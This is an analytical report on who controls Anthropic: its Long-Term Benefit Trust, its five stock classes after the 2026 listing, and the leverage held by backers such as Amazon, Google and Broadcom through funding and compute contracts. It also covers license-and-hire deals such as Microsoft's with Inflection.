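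### The Long-Term Benefit Trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for a 2021 funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to look for weaknesses in the design. The final version depends on a class of stock, Class T, which Anthropic issued only to the trust.

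Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must pursue a stated purpose rather than the interests of particular people. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the agreement gives the right to enforce it to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The public does not have this right, but a large backer might if non-voting shares count towards the minimum stake.

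The trustees were to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They would have a majority within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best when few people have to agree, and that outside checks matter more as its effects on society grow. It also gave investors from that year's funding round and later ones a board seat of their own.

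Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Zach Robinson of the nonprofit Effective Ventures US. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a successor.

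The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse for some reasons, including to protect confidential customer information. This exception could matter in a dispute with a backer, because backers also buy and resell Claude, and the trustees might need to see the contracts for those deals to judge how much pressure the board was under.

### Whether shareholders could undo the trust

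The 2023 agreements allowed three ways of changing the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this last method a failsafe and say that the required supermajority grows over time.

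Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing how large the supermajority had to be. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach it. He added that they might never need to use the failsafe, because trustees who knew investors could take away their powers might avoid doing anything investors disliked. He asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and suspected it had kept the details private because they would look bad.

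The drafters had already explained that they included the failsafe because nobody had tried such a trust before and shareholders needed some protection if the trustees misused their powers. The threshold rises because the drafters expected the need for commitment to increase as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. This is a reasonable case for having a failsafe, but the drafters gave no percentages either, so they left Stein-Perlman's question about how easy it is to use unanswered.

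Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think the failsafe makes the trust workable. According to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, they worry about mission guardians nobody can remove, and argue that in 2023 OpenAI's directors harmed both investors and their own cause. Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to influence the company but to back off when investors strongly object, because "they don't want to be thrown out".

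Stein-Perlman and Fried therefore expect the same behaviour from the trustees but disagree about whether it is desirable. Fried's argument works best if investors object strongly only to reckless plans. But investors might object just as strongly if the board withheld a very profitable model because it was dangerous, and the trust exists largely for such decisions.

It was also unclear which document contained the failsafe for overriding the trust. Stein-Perlman, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, concluded from the charter that Class T stock would last forever unless the trust itself agreed to convert it, though he thought this reading "seems crazy". *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reads the amended charter of September 2026 in much the same way. Converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities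 of several other classes, so any power to override the trust had to come from the trust agreement, which was still private. Both readings are hard to reconcile with the drafters' statement that the charter and the trust agreement use the same amendment process.

### How the trust filled its seats

The trust was slow to start electing directors. Vox had reported that the trust would elect one in the autumn of 2023, but the first one Anthropic announced, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024. By February 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four. Anthropic announced in April that directors appointed by the trust formed a majority, more than a year before the deadline.

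The majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps resigned on 22 May, and loops reports that his seat was still empty in early October. Three of the six remaining directors held seats filled by the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

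The empty seat therefore left the trust without its majority while Anthropic was designing the founders' new voting rights, which press reports first described in August. A full board might well have approved the same plan, but the right to elect four directors gives the trust little protection while only three are in office.

Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, was more concerned about who the trustees were. By the summer of 2026 only three remained: the foreign policy expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Shah. Kingston thought they could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption, but was less sure they could do so for the risk of people losing control of AI systems. The trust had lost its specialists in AI safety. It has since added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.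 One of its five places was still vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

This matters for bargaining because the trustees' main power is choosing directors. If a backer argues that a safety test is excessive, directors with no technical background will have to rely on Anthropic's managers to judge the claim. Experienced executives may still be better than researchers at recognising a bluff in a commercial negotiation.

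### Five classes of stock

When it listed, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes. It sold only one of them, Class A, to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes | How it can change or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Does not convert |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
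| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a single share | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No expiry date |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with a single share | None | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only | Employees lose it if they join a competitor |

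Class F and Class T shares give control over different votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two together as if they were parts of one total. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, in which the trust has no say.

Class N, the class that matters most to the backers, carries the same financial rights as public shareholders have, including the same price per share in a sale. Its holders cannot elect directors or vote on shareholder proposals, and they vote only where the law requires it, which is a narrow exception. Delaware law generally lets the holders of a class vote on a charter amendment that would specifically worsen that class's rights. Amazon and Google together own most of Class N, so they could probably block an amendment aimed at their own shares, but they could not use this right to influence the release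 of a model or the choice of a chief executive.

### Working through the votes

A shareholder with 20% of all Class A shares has 20% of 49.9%, or about 10%, of the general vote and cannot outvote the founders on anything. That stake would cost over $180 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. This estimate is based on Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which owns 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Class N accounts for at least a third of these, leaving about 11 billion in Class A.

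Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public, including the underwriters' extra allotment. The buyers paid $93.5 billion for about a tenth of Class A shares, which gave them about 5% of the general vote. Anthropic warned in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

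The founders have more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each. If the estimate of 11 billion Class A shares is right, they hold about 15% of the class, which adds 7 or 8 percentage points and gives them 57–58% of the vote when they all agree. These extra votes will shrink as the founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares. Class F's share of the vote will stay the same because new share issues do not dilute it, and a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how Class F votes.

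A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of the seven can control it. If two left, three of the remaining five could do so, and if only three founders remained, two people would control 50.1% of the vote. Founders leave the group if they quit Anthropic, die, sell too many shares, or are removed for serious misconduct or other "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. Successors apparently count towards the minimum number of founders, so Class F could last longer than the original seven stay at Anthropic.

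If no majority of founders can agree, Class F votes in the same proportions as Class A. For example, if Class A splits 60% to 40% in favour of a proposal, the founders' 50.1% splits the same way and the proposal passes with 60% of the whole general vote. A shareholder with 20% of Class A, who normally has about 10% of the general vote, then accounts for 20% of it. A deadlock is more likely after one of the seven founders has left, because the remaining six can split evenly on a yes-or-no question, while seven cannot if they all vote. The deadlock gives more power to Class A holders, but Amazon and Google gain none through their Class N shares.

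A backer also can't gain votes by selling its stake, because the shares generally become Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, and the buyer gets the votes. If Anthropic had 100 shares, 65 in Class A and 35 in Class N, and a backer sold 15 of its Class N shares to one investment fund, there would be 80 Class A shares. The fund would own almost 19% of them, which would give it about 9% of the general vote. Class A as a whole would still have 49.9% of that vote, so the other Class A holders would lose influence, but the founders would keep all their influence from Class F.

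A large backer could still put some pressure on the board by offering its stake to an investor whom the directors would rather not have as a voting shareholder, or by selling quickly and pushing down the share price. The first threat is weak while Class F exists. It would become stronger afterwards, when an investor with a fifth of Class A would have 20% of the general vote.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once Class F is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size. Each group will serve for three years, with only one facing election each year. If the three seats filled by shareholders are spread across the groups, a new majority shareholder would need about three years to win them all. The trust would still elect the other four directors, which is why Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left.

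A backer could in principle end Class F sooner by hiring founders. If five of the seven left and nobody replaced them, the class would end after 90 days. The backer would gain no votes, but it would remove the people best able to resist other shareholders.

### How founders and employees can override the trust

Overriding the trust is much harder for investors now than before the listing, when critics feared they could do it. Shareholders other than the founders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, and less once the founders' own Class A shares are subtracted, so they cannot form even a simple majority if the founders vote together against them. Amazon and Google could not join them, because their Class N shares do not count in that vote.

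On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the power to override the trust has passed to the founders and employees acting together. The founders cast the Class F votes, and employees have Class E shares, which carry votes only on specified matters intended to protect the company's structure. The founders therefore cannot set the trust aside through the general vote alone. They would also have to persuade employees, who may fear losing an independent check on their employers.

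Employees lose their Class E shares if they move to a competitor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic, so they cannot gain influence over the trust by hiring Anthropic's staff. Mass hiring could still change who votes. If the employees most worried about safety left, the founders might find the rest easier to persuade.

Zinner reports that one of the four seats elected by the trust needs an additional approval. A refusal could keep the seat empty, though it would not let anyone else fill it. The board would then have three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen in the general vote, as it did in the summer of 2026. Unless the trust could find a candidate who satisfied everyone, it would keep all its rights but lose its working majority. If the trust expected a refusal, it might also choose a more acceptable candidate from the start, and outsiders would never learn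 that it had preferred someone else.

Fried's argument needs revising after these changes. He expected fear of investors to restrain the trustees, but the trustees now have more reason to worry about the founders and employees. These groups know far more than outside investors about whether a model is safe, and some joined Anthropic because of its mission. They also own a great deal of its stock, so they would lose money if a backer threatened to withdraw and the share price fell. A backer without a vote could therefore still influence those who can vote.

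### From investors to founders

Popular AI accepts that the new structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but objects that it concentrates authority in a small group. A stronger objection is that Anthropic moved power from investors to the founders rather than to its public mission. Looking at the board seats is a rough way to test this claim.

| Who elects directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
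|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four | Four |
| Common shareholders | Two | No separate seats |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | One | No separate seat |
| General vote, with 50.1% held by the founders | No seats | Three |

The listing left the trust with the same number of seats, but it eliminated the investors' own seat and gave the founders a majority of the vote for the other three. Investors had also had some influence through their director. loops notes that earlier versions of the charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve matters listed in an unpublished agreement. The trust's four directors made up 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not have met that threshold alone. Anthropic had dropped this rule from the charter by September 2026, although another private agreement may still have given the investors' director some powers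 before the listing.

On this evidence, the objection is right about the listing itself but less convincing over a longer period. The trust could elect one director out of five in 2023 and four out of seven by February 2026, a large transfer of formal power to a body with no financial stake. The founders' new share did not reverse that change. The main exception is the override, which lets the founders reverse it later if the employees agree.

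Anthropic argues that giving power to the founders serves the mission because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of it. It can point to some decisions that cost it money. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. These examples suggest that the founders will give up some revenue, but they are weaker evidence of how the founders would act in a conflict with a major backer, since neither decision is known to have caused one. Limiting access to a dangerous model may also have protected Anthropic from lawsuits and regulation.

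Investors accepted the change, or at least did not stop it. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking its shareholders to approve it. Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes of stock have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that founder control improves results, because the companies investors most want to own are also the ones that can most easily deny them votes.

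In 2026, Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive taking a company public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Ordinary shares could not have given him and his colleagues control. They got control because investors cared far more about buying shares than about voting. That bargaining strength may not last, but Amodei and his colleagues do not have to win the votes again each time Anthropic raises money, so they benefit from having made the deal when they did.

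### Rights on paper and decisions in practice

A charter is good evidence of who can elect a director, who can block an amendment and what happens when a shareholder sells. Under Anthropic's charter, Amazon cannot use its Class N shares to vote out the board, and Google cannot join with public shareholders to replace the founders' candidates.

It is much less informative about a decision to release a model. The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, so they can act mainly by advising the company and choosing and replacing directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to warn them before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning gave them time to object but no veto of their own. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker,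 2026) that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

Frazier also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The rules reduce this risk a little by requiring the trustees to reappoint one another every year, though they can serve unlimited terms. The company also has a chance to influence the choice, because the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, can sit on that committee because Nasdaq exempts the company from its usual requirement that such committees be independent. The exemption applies because the trust controls a majority of the board.

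The private agreements could matter more than any of this. In October, loops pointed out that the trust was a party to a voting agreement that Anthropic had not published, and that this agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. If so, the right to elect four directors would give the trust less power than it appears to, though an agreement that only deals with procedure would change little.

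The four directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could in principle outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei, just as four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman. OpenAI's crisis suggests that the trust would be weakest against Anthropic's founders and employees, who could revolt as OpenAI's employees did. They can also legally override the trust, whereas OpenAI's employees had no vote. Unless the trust won over a large part of the staff before acting, the directors it chose could lose both the company's cooperation and the trust's legal protection.

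The trust is stronger when it only needs its directors to refuse something, such as a backer's request for early access to a dangerous model. Four votes are enough to reject it, and nobody has to follow a new leader afterwards. Refusing could still hurt Anthropic, even though the backer has no votes, if Anthropic depended on that backer for computing capacity under a contract that the charter does not mention.

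## What Anthropic's suppliers and funders can still withhold

According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting Class N stock are "primarily strategic business partners". Several of these partners supply Anthropic with computing power and customers, and have also conditionally promised it more money. Anthropic disclosed many of the conditions when it filed for its listing in October 2026. They roughly show what a backer could withhold in a dispute and how much that would hurt Anthropic.

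### Funding that depends on revenue and chips

In the spring of 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic and promised more funding if Anthropic met certain conditions. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, puts this additional funding at up to $20 billion, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. To get it, Anthropic must meet targets for its revenue over the preceding twelve months and conditions under certain computing contracts with other companies. Google can defer money tied to the revenue targets. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, gives the conditional amount as $30 billion, but Zinner's lower figure comes from the prospectus.

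The revenue targets could affect safety decisions even if neither Anthropic nor Google meant them to. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for more testing, revenue would grow more slowly. If it fell short of the targets, Google could withhold money just when Anthropic had less of its own. Google would not have to object to the delay or even know the reason for it. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, but it redacted the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay would have to be for Anthropic to miss them.

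Amazon will pay up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic meets computing capacity milestones under their commercial contracts. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* gave the conditional amount in April as $20 billion, so Amazon had probably paid one installment by the autumn. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips arrived and went into use.

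An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom, which will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of the quarterly rent, so Anthropic never receives the financing as cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $10 billion of notes left unpaid for three years would grow to about $13.1 billion at the lower rate and $14.7 billion at the higher one. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, puts the rent at about $125.2 billion over five years, so the notes could cover about a third of it.

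Google and AMD invested part of their conditional commitments early by buying shares in the private sale at the listing. Google's $10 billion purchase halved the amount Anthropic can still request from it. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counts towards its $5 billion commitment, so Anthropic will receive no new money for meeting the first milestones.

| Backer | Conditional funding left after the listing | Condition | Likely effect of holding back a model |
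|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Revenue targets and terms in other computing contracts | Google could defer payment if revenue fell short |
| Amazon | $15 billion | Computing capacity milestones | Small, unless Anthropic also took less capacity |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Delivery and use of AMD's chips | Small, unless Anthropic put off installing chips |
| Broadcom | $42 billion in notes | Anthropic can use them only for chip rent | Small, unless Anthropic fell into breach |

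### Amazon's 12% limit and its 14.6% stake

Amazon agreed to limit its ownership of Anthropic to 12%, yet it held 14.6% after the listing. Both figures appear to be right because they are percentages of different totals.

The limit restricts only the conversion of Amazon's notes, which date from 2023 and 2024. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives their conversion prices as about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, compared with an offering price of $83. Notes for 293 million shares were converted at the listing, and notes for another 1.55 billion were not. With the preferred stock it already owned, Amazon held 1.94 billion of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding, or 14.6%.

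The preferred stock alone came to 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4% of outstanding shares. If the limit counted only outstanding shares, none of the notes could have converted. It must therefore use a larger total, probably one that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employee awards. Cape Fear Advisors puts this total at 18.14 billion shares. Without Amazon's own unconverted notes, it is about 16.6 billion, of which Amazon holds 11.7%. The contract may define the total somewhat differently, but one would expect a figure just under 12%.

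Amazon's limit does little to protect Anthropic's board, because Amazon can waive it whenever it likes. Google can do the same with its 14.99% limit. More of Amazon's notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the limit, but only into non-voting shares.

The unconverted notes give Amazon one way to withhold money. When they mature, Amazon can deduct what Anthropic owes it from certain payments due to Anthropic, a right known as set-off. The notes had a face value of $6.2 billion before the listing, but the shares they convert into were worth about $153 billion at the offering price. So Amazon would want the shares, and would use set-off only if Anthropic's share price had collapsed.

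### What the cash protects

Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The listing and the private sale brought Anthropic about $117 billion after fees. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that it already had $131 billion on hand before then.

The $117 billion would cover about twenty months of the commitments at the first year's rate, but only 13% of the full $900 billion. Adding the earlier cash brings the total to about $248 billion, or 28%, before subtracting whatever Anthropic has spent since.

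The listing made it much easier for the board to refuse an investor's demand, because Anthropic can keep paying its bills during a long dispute. In bargaining theory terms, it raised Anthropic's disagreement payoff, which is what the company gets if no deal is reached. Google, Amazon and AMD could together withhold $27.5 billion of conditional cash, about a ninth of what Anthropic has.

The cash helps Anthropic less in bargaining with a supplier. Mowshowitz expects the company to need even more computing power than it has contracted for. New data centres take time to build, even with plenty of money. Moving to another supplier's chips would also be slow, as Anthropic said in April that it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

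Anthropic can end its main contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. This should discourage suppliers from cutting off promised capacity, since Anthropic might then escape its minimum payments. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so a supplier that delivered late would also be paid late. Suppliers have more freedom to withhold what the contracts do not promise, such as extra capacity in a shortage or early access to a new chip.

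SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, can withdraw more directly. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI, a competitor, could therefore take away capacity worth about $37 billion a year without breaking its contract. The deal is also the largest commitment Anthropic could cancel if it needed less computing.

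### If growth slows or a model stays unreleased

Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have not made matching commitments to Anthropic. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but it also expects its growth rate to fall.

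We can roughly estimate how long the cash would last. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Most of the large contracts end by 2033, so suppose that Anthropic pays $70.7 billion in the first year and the remaining $829 billion evenly over the next six, or about $138 billion a year.

| Annual revenue | Shortfall in the first year | Shortfall in each later year | How long $117 billion lasts | How long $248 billion lasts |
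|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $67 billion | $4 billion | $71 billion | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Falls by half to $34 billion | $37 billion | $105 billion | 1.8 years | 3 years |

These periods would be shorter if the calculation included salaries and other costs, but it also treats all $900 billion as unavoidable, although Anthropic could cancel the SpaceXAI contracts and some payments depend on future deliveries. Still, a backer could not credibly tell the board in 2027 that holding back one model for six months would bankrupt the company. A backer could say this more credibly about several years without growth, because revenue would have to double from its third-quarter rate just to cover the later payments.

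Anthropic can keep selling its existing models while a new one is unreleased, but it risks losing customers to a rival's newer model, and they can switch quickly. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. Anthropic still grew 45% in those three months, so even a quarter that was poor by its standards left it far from the scenarios in the table.

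In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers. If it slowed research and trained fewer models, it could use the capacity for safety research or sell more of it to customers, but it would still owe the minimum payments. Google and Amazon would get those payments whether or not Anthropic released a particular model, so they have less reason to object to a delay as suppliers, though their shares give them a stronger reason to object.

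### What the backers would lose

Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon and Google had made a combined paper gain of about $260 billion on Anthropic by the time it listed. Alphabet, Google's parent, had reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on a private stake. Nolan reports that in the first quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its position.

At the offering price, Amazon's Anthropic shares and unconverted notes were worth about $289 billion. If a public dispute reduced Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $29 billion on paper, more than it would receive from Anthropic's minimum orders over two and a half years. Google would lose about $15 billion, or nearly a year of Anthropic's orders. A paper loss may reverse, though, while the orders bring in real revenue.

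Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, puts the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitments at 1.5% of total revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Alphabet. Anthropic matters more to the suppliers' cloud businesses. Its average yearly commitments equal roughly 9% of the 2025 revenue of Amazon's cloud division (about $129 billion) and 28% of Google's (about $59 billion). Both divisions have grown since, so the current shares are probably smaller.

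Other suppliers depend on Anthropic far more. Its commitments equal 39% of annual revenue at Broadcom, 63% at SpaceX and about 2,300% at Nscale, a young data centre company. In another part of *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors reports that Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of debt owed by a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. These companies are therefore exposed to hold-up by Anthropic.

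The two large cloud companies could therefore withstand the loss of Anthropic's orders more easily than Broadcom or Nscale could, but they would lose heavily as shareholders, so a public threat would be expensive for either of them. They could still press Anthropic privately, and a shareholder with $150 billion at stake has a strong reason to do so if it thinks the board is delaying a profitable model without good cause.

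### Investors' conduct in two disputes

In July 2025 WIRED reported that Dario Amodei had told staff in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, but thought Anthropic would struggle to remain a leading developer without the region's capital, which he put at $100 billion or more. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control, but warned that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could still give them some "soft power" and make later requests harder to resist. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise on those terms, and to hold firm if investors asked for more.

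The message is good evidence because it was awkward for Amodei and he did not write it for the public. It describes the same influence an investor has when it provides a tranche with no written condition, since the company has to guess what would put the investor off. Sovereign wealth funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi were among Anthropic's investors by June 2026, but nobody has reported that they asked for anything beyond a return. The listing has since weakened this kind of influence by raising about as much as Amodei had hoped to find in the Gulf, mostly from public investors who cannot bargain with the board individually.

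In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Reuters reported in early March that some investors were trying to calm the dispute. Amodei had discussed it with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had also been in contact with Anthropic's executives. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration, and some were reportedly frustrated with how Amodei had dealt with officials. These investors seem to have objected more to his diplomacy than to the two restrictions.

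Anthropic kept the restrictions and sued the government. Microsoft filed a court brief in its support, and all three cloud companies said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work. Google and Amazon also agreed to their new investments that spring, so Anthropic did not lose their money by refusing the Pentagon. The company was in a strong position after a February funding round that valued it at $380 billion. The case fits the prediction that a board with plenty of cash concedes less, but it is a weak test of how Anthropic would resist a backer, because the demand came from the government and the backers had their own reasons to want the label removed.

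No public evidence shows Google, Amazon or Broadcom using their contract terms to pressure Anthropic. Zinner warns that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them. Google and AMD gave up some of their leverage by paying $12.5 billion before Anthropic had met the conditions, although they may have just wanted the shares. But directors who know about Google's revenue targets may still choose an earlier release date to meet them, even if nobody at Google mentions the targets. Outsiders could detect this only from the board's papers, or from a case in which the directors knowingly missed a target and Google had to decide whether to pay.

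### Whether Anthropic can afford to slow down

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors' money has made it practically impossible for AI companies to slow down, because that money "bets on speed". The paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

Part of the argument is too strong. Suppliers cannot recover what they have already spent on data centres whether or not Anthropic hurries, so only the payments still due can force it to hurry. On the figures above, Anthropic could make those payments for a year or more without growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues also give no example of a funder blocking a pause. They infer that funders would do so from what funders stand to gain.

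The argument is more convincing about a slowdown lasting several years. It also applies to future contracts, since each new commitment raises the revenue that Anthropic must earn later. But Anthropic's managers choose to sign these contracts. Mowshowitz interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. Anthropic may therefore have strategic reasons to move fast even if every backer were patient.

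Anthropic says the whole industry has to slow down together. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to improve their most capable models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will bring in the evaluators on its own but thinks most of the other measures are useless unless its competitors adopt them too.

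There is a good case for this position, since a company that paused alone would lose customers to rivals that kept developing dangerous systems. It is also convenient for a company with $900 billion of commitments, because it lets Anthropic support a slowdown without slowing down itself until its competitors agree to.

An industry-wide pause would not remove the bills either. It would protect revenue by stopping customers from leaving for a newer model. But every developer would need less training capacity at the same time, so suppliers would have trouble finding other customers and little reason to let Anthropic out of its contracts. If Anthropic paused alone while computing power was scarce, Google or Amazon could resell the capacity and might agree to lower payments, although the buyers would probably be the competitors Anthropic feared. The minimum payments to Google and Amazon are subject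 to certain adjustments and exceptions. How long Anthropic's board could afford to take part in an agreed or legally required pause could depend on whether the pause qualified for one of these.

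## Deals that hire the staff, and what competition authorities found

A large technology company can weaken an AI company's board by hiring away its researchers, without withholding money or computing capacity. Since 2024 several have done this through *license-and-hire deals*, in which they hire a smaller company's key staff and license its technology but don't buy the company. Competition authorities have closely studied one of these deals, along with the partnerships behind OpenAI and Anthropic, with access to internal documents that the companies have never published.

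### How Microsoft took over Inflection's work

Inflection AI made Pi, a chatbot meant to be friendly as well as accurate. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money when the two companies made their deal in March 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined files from both, and the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists what Microsoft did:

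1. It offered individual jobs to Inflection's employees. Almost the whole team accepted, including the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and the chief scientist, Karén Simonyan. According to Microsoft, the offers did not depend on a minimum number of people accepting.
2. It paid for a licence to Inflection's technology. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could go on using the technology and license it to others.
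3. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. It enlarged Inflection's credit line and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
5. It lent some of the engineers back for a while, to help Inflection's new staff run the existing products.

The CMA redacted the sums. GZERO Media's *An inflection point for Microsoft* puts the payment at $650 million and reports that Inflection was using it to pay off its investors. Bloomberg reported at the time that $620 million of this was for the licence and $30 million for the waiver of claims.

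The licence fee served much the same purpose as a purchase price. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. The fee also gave Inflection's investors a reason not to fight the deal. Microsoft did not want the rest of the company because it already had its own chatbot and had no use for Pi's brand or users.

After the deal with Microsoft, Inflection's board still governed a company with cash, code and a product, but almost none of the people who had built its technology. A new chief executive started on the day Microsoft announced the deal. Inflection switched its focus from consumers to business customers, and in August 2024 it limited how many messages Pi's free users could send, to save computing power. The CMA observed that technology in this field quickly becomes obsolete unless people with the right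 expertise keep developing it. A board that keeps the code without the team therefore holds an asset that starts losing value immediately.

### Similar deals since 2024

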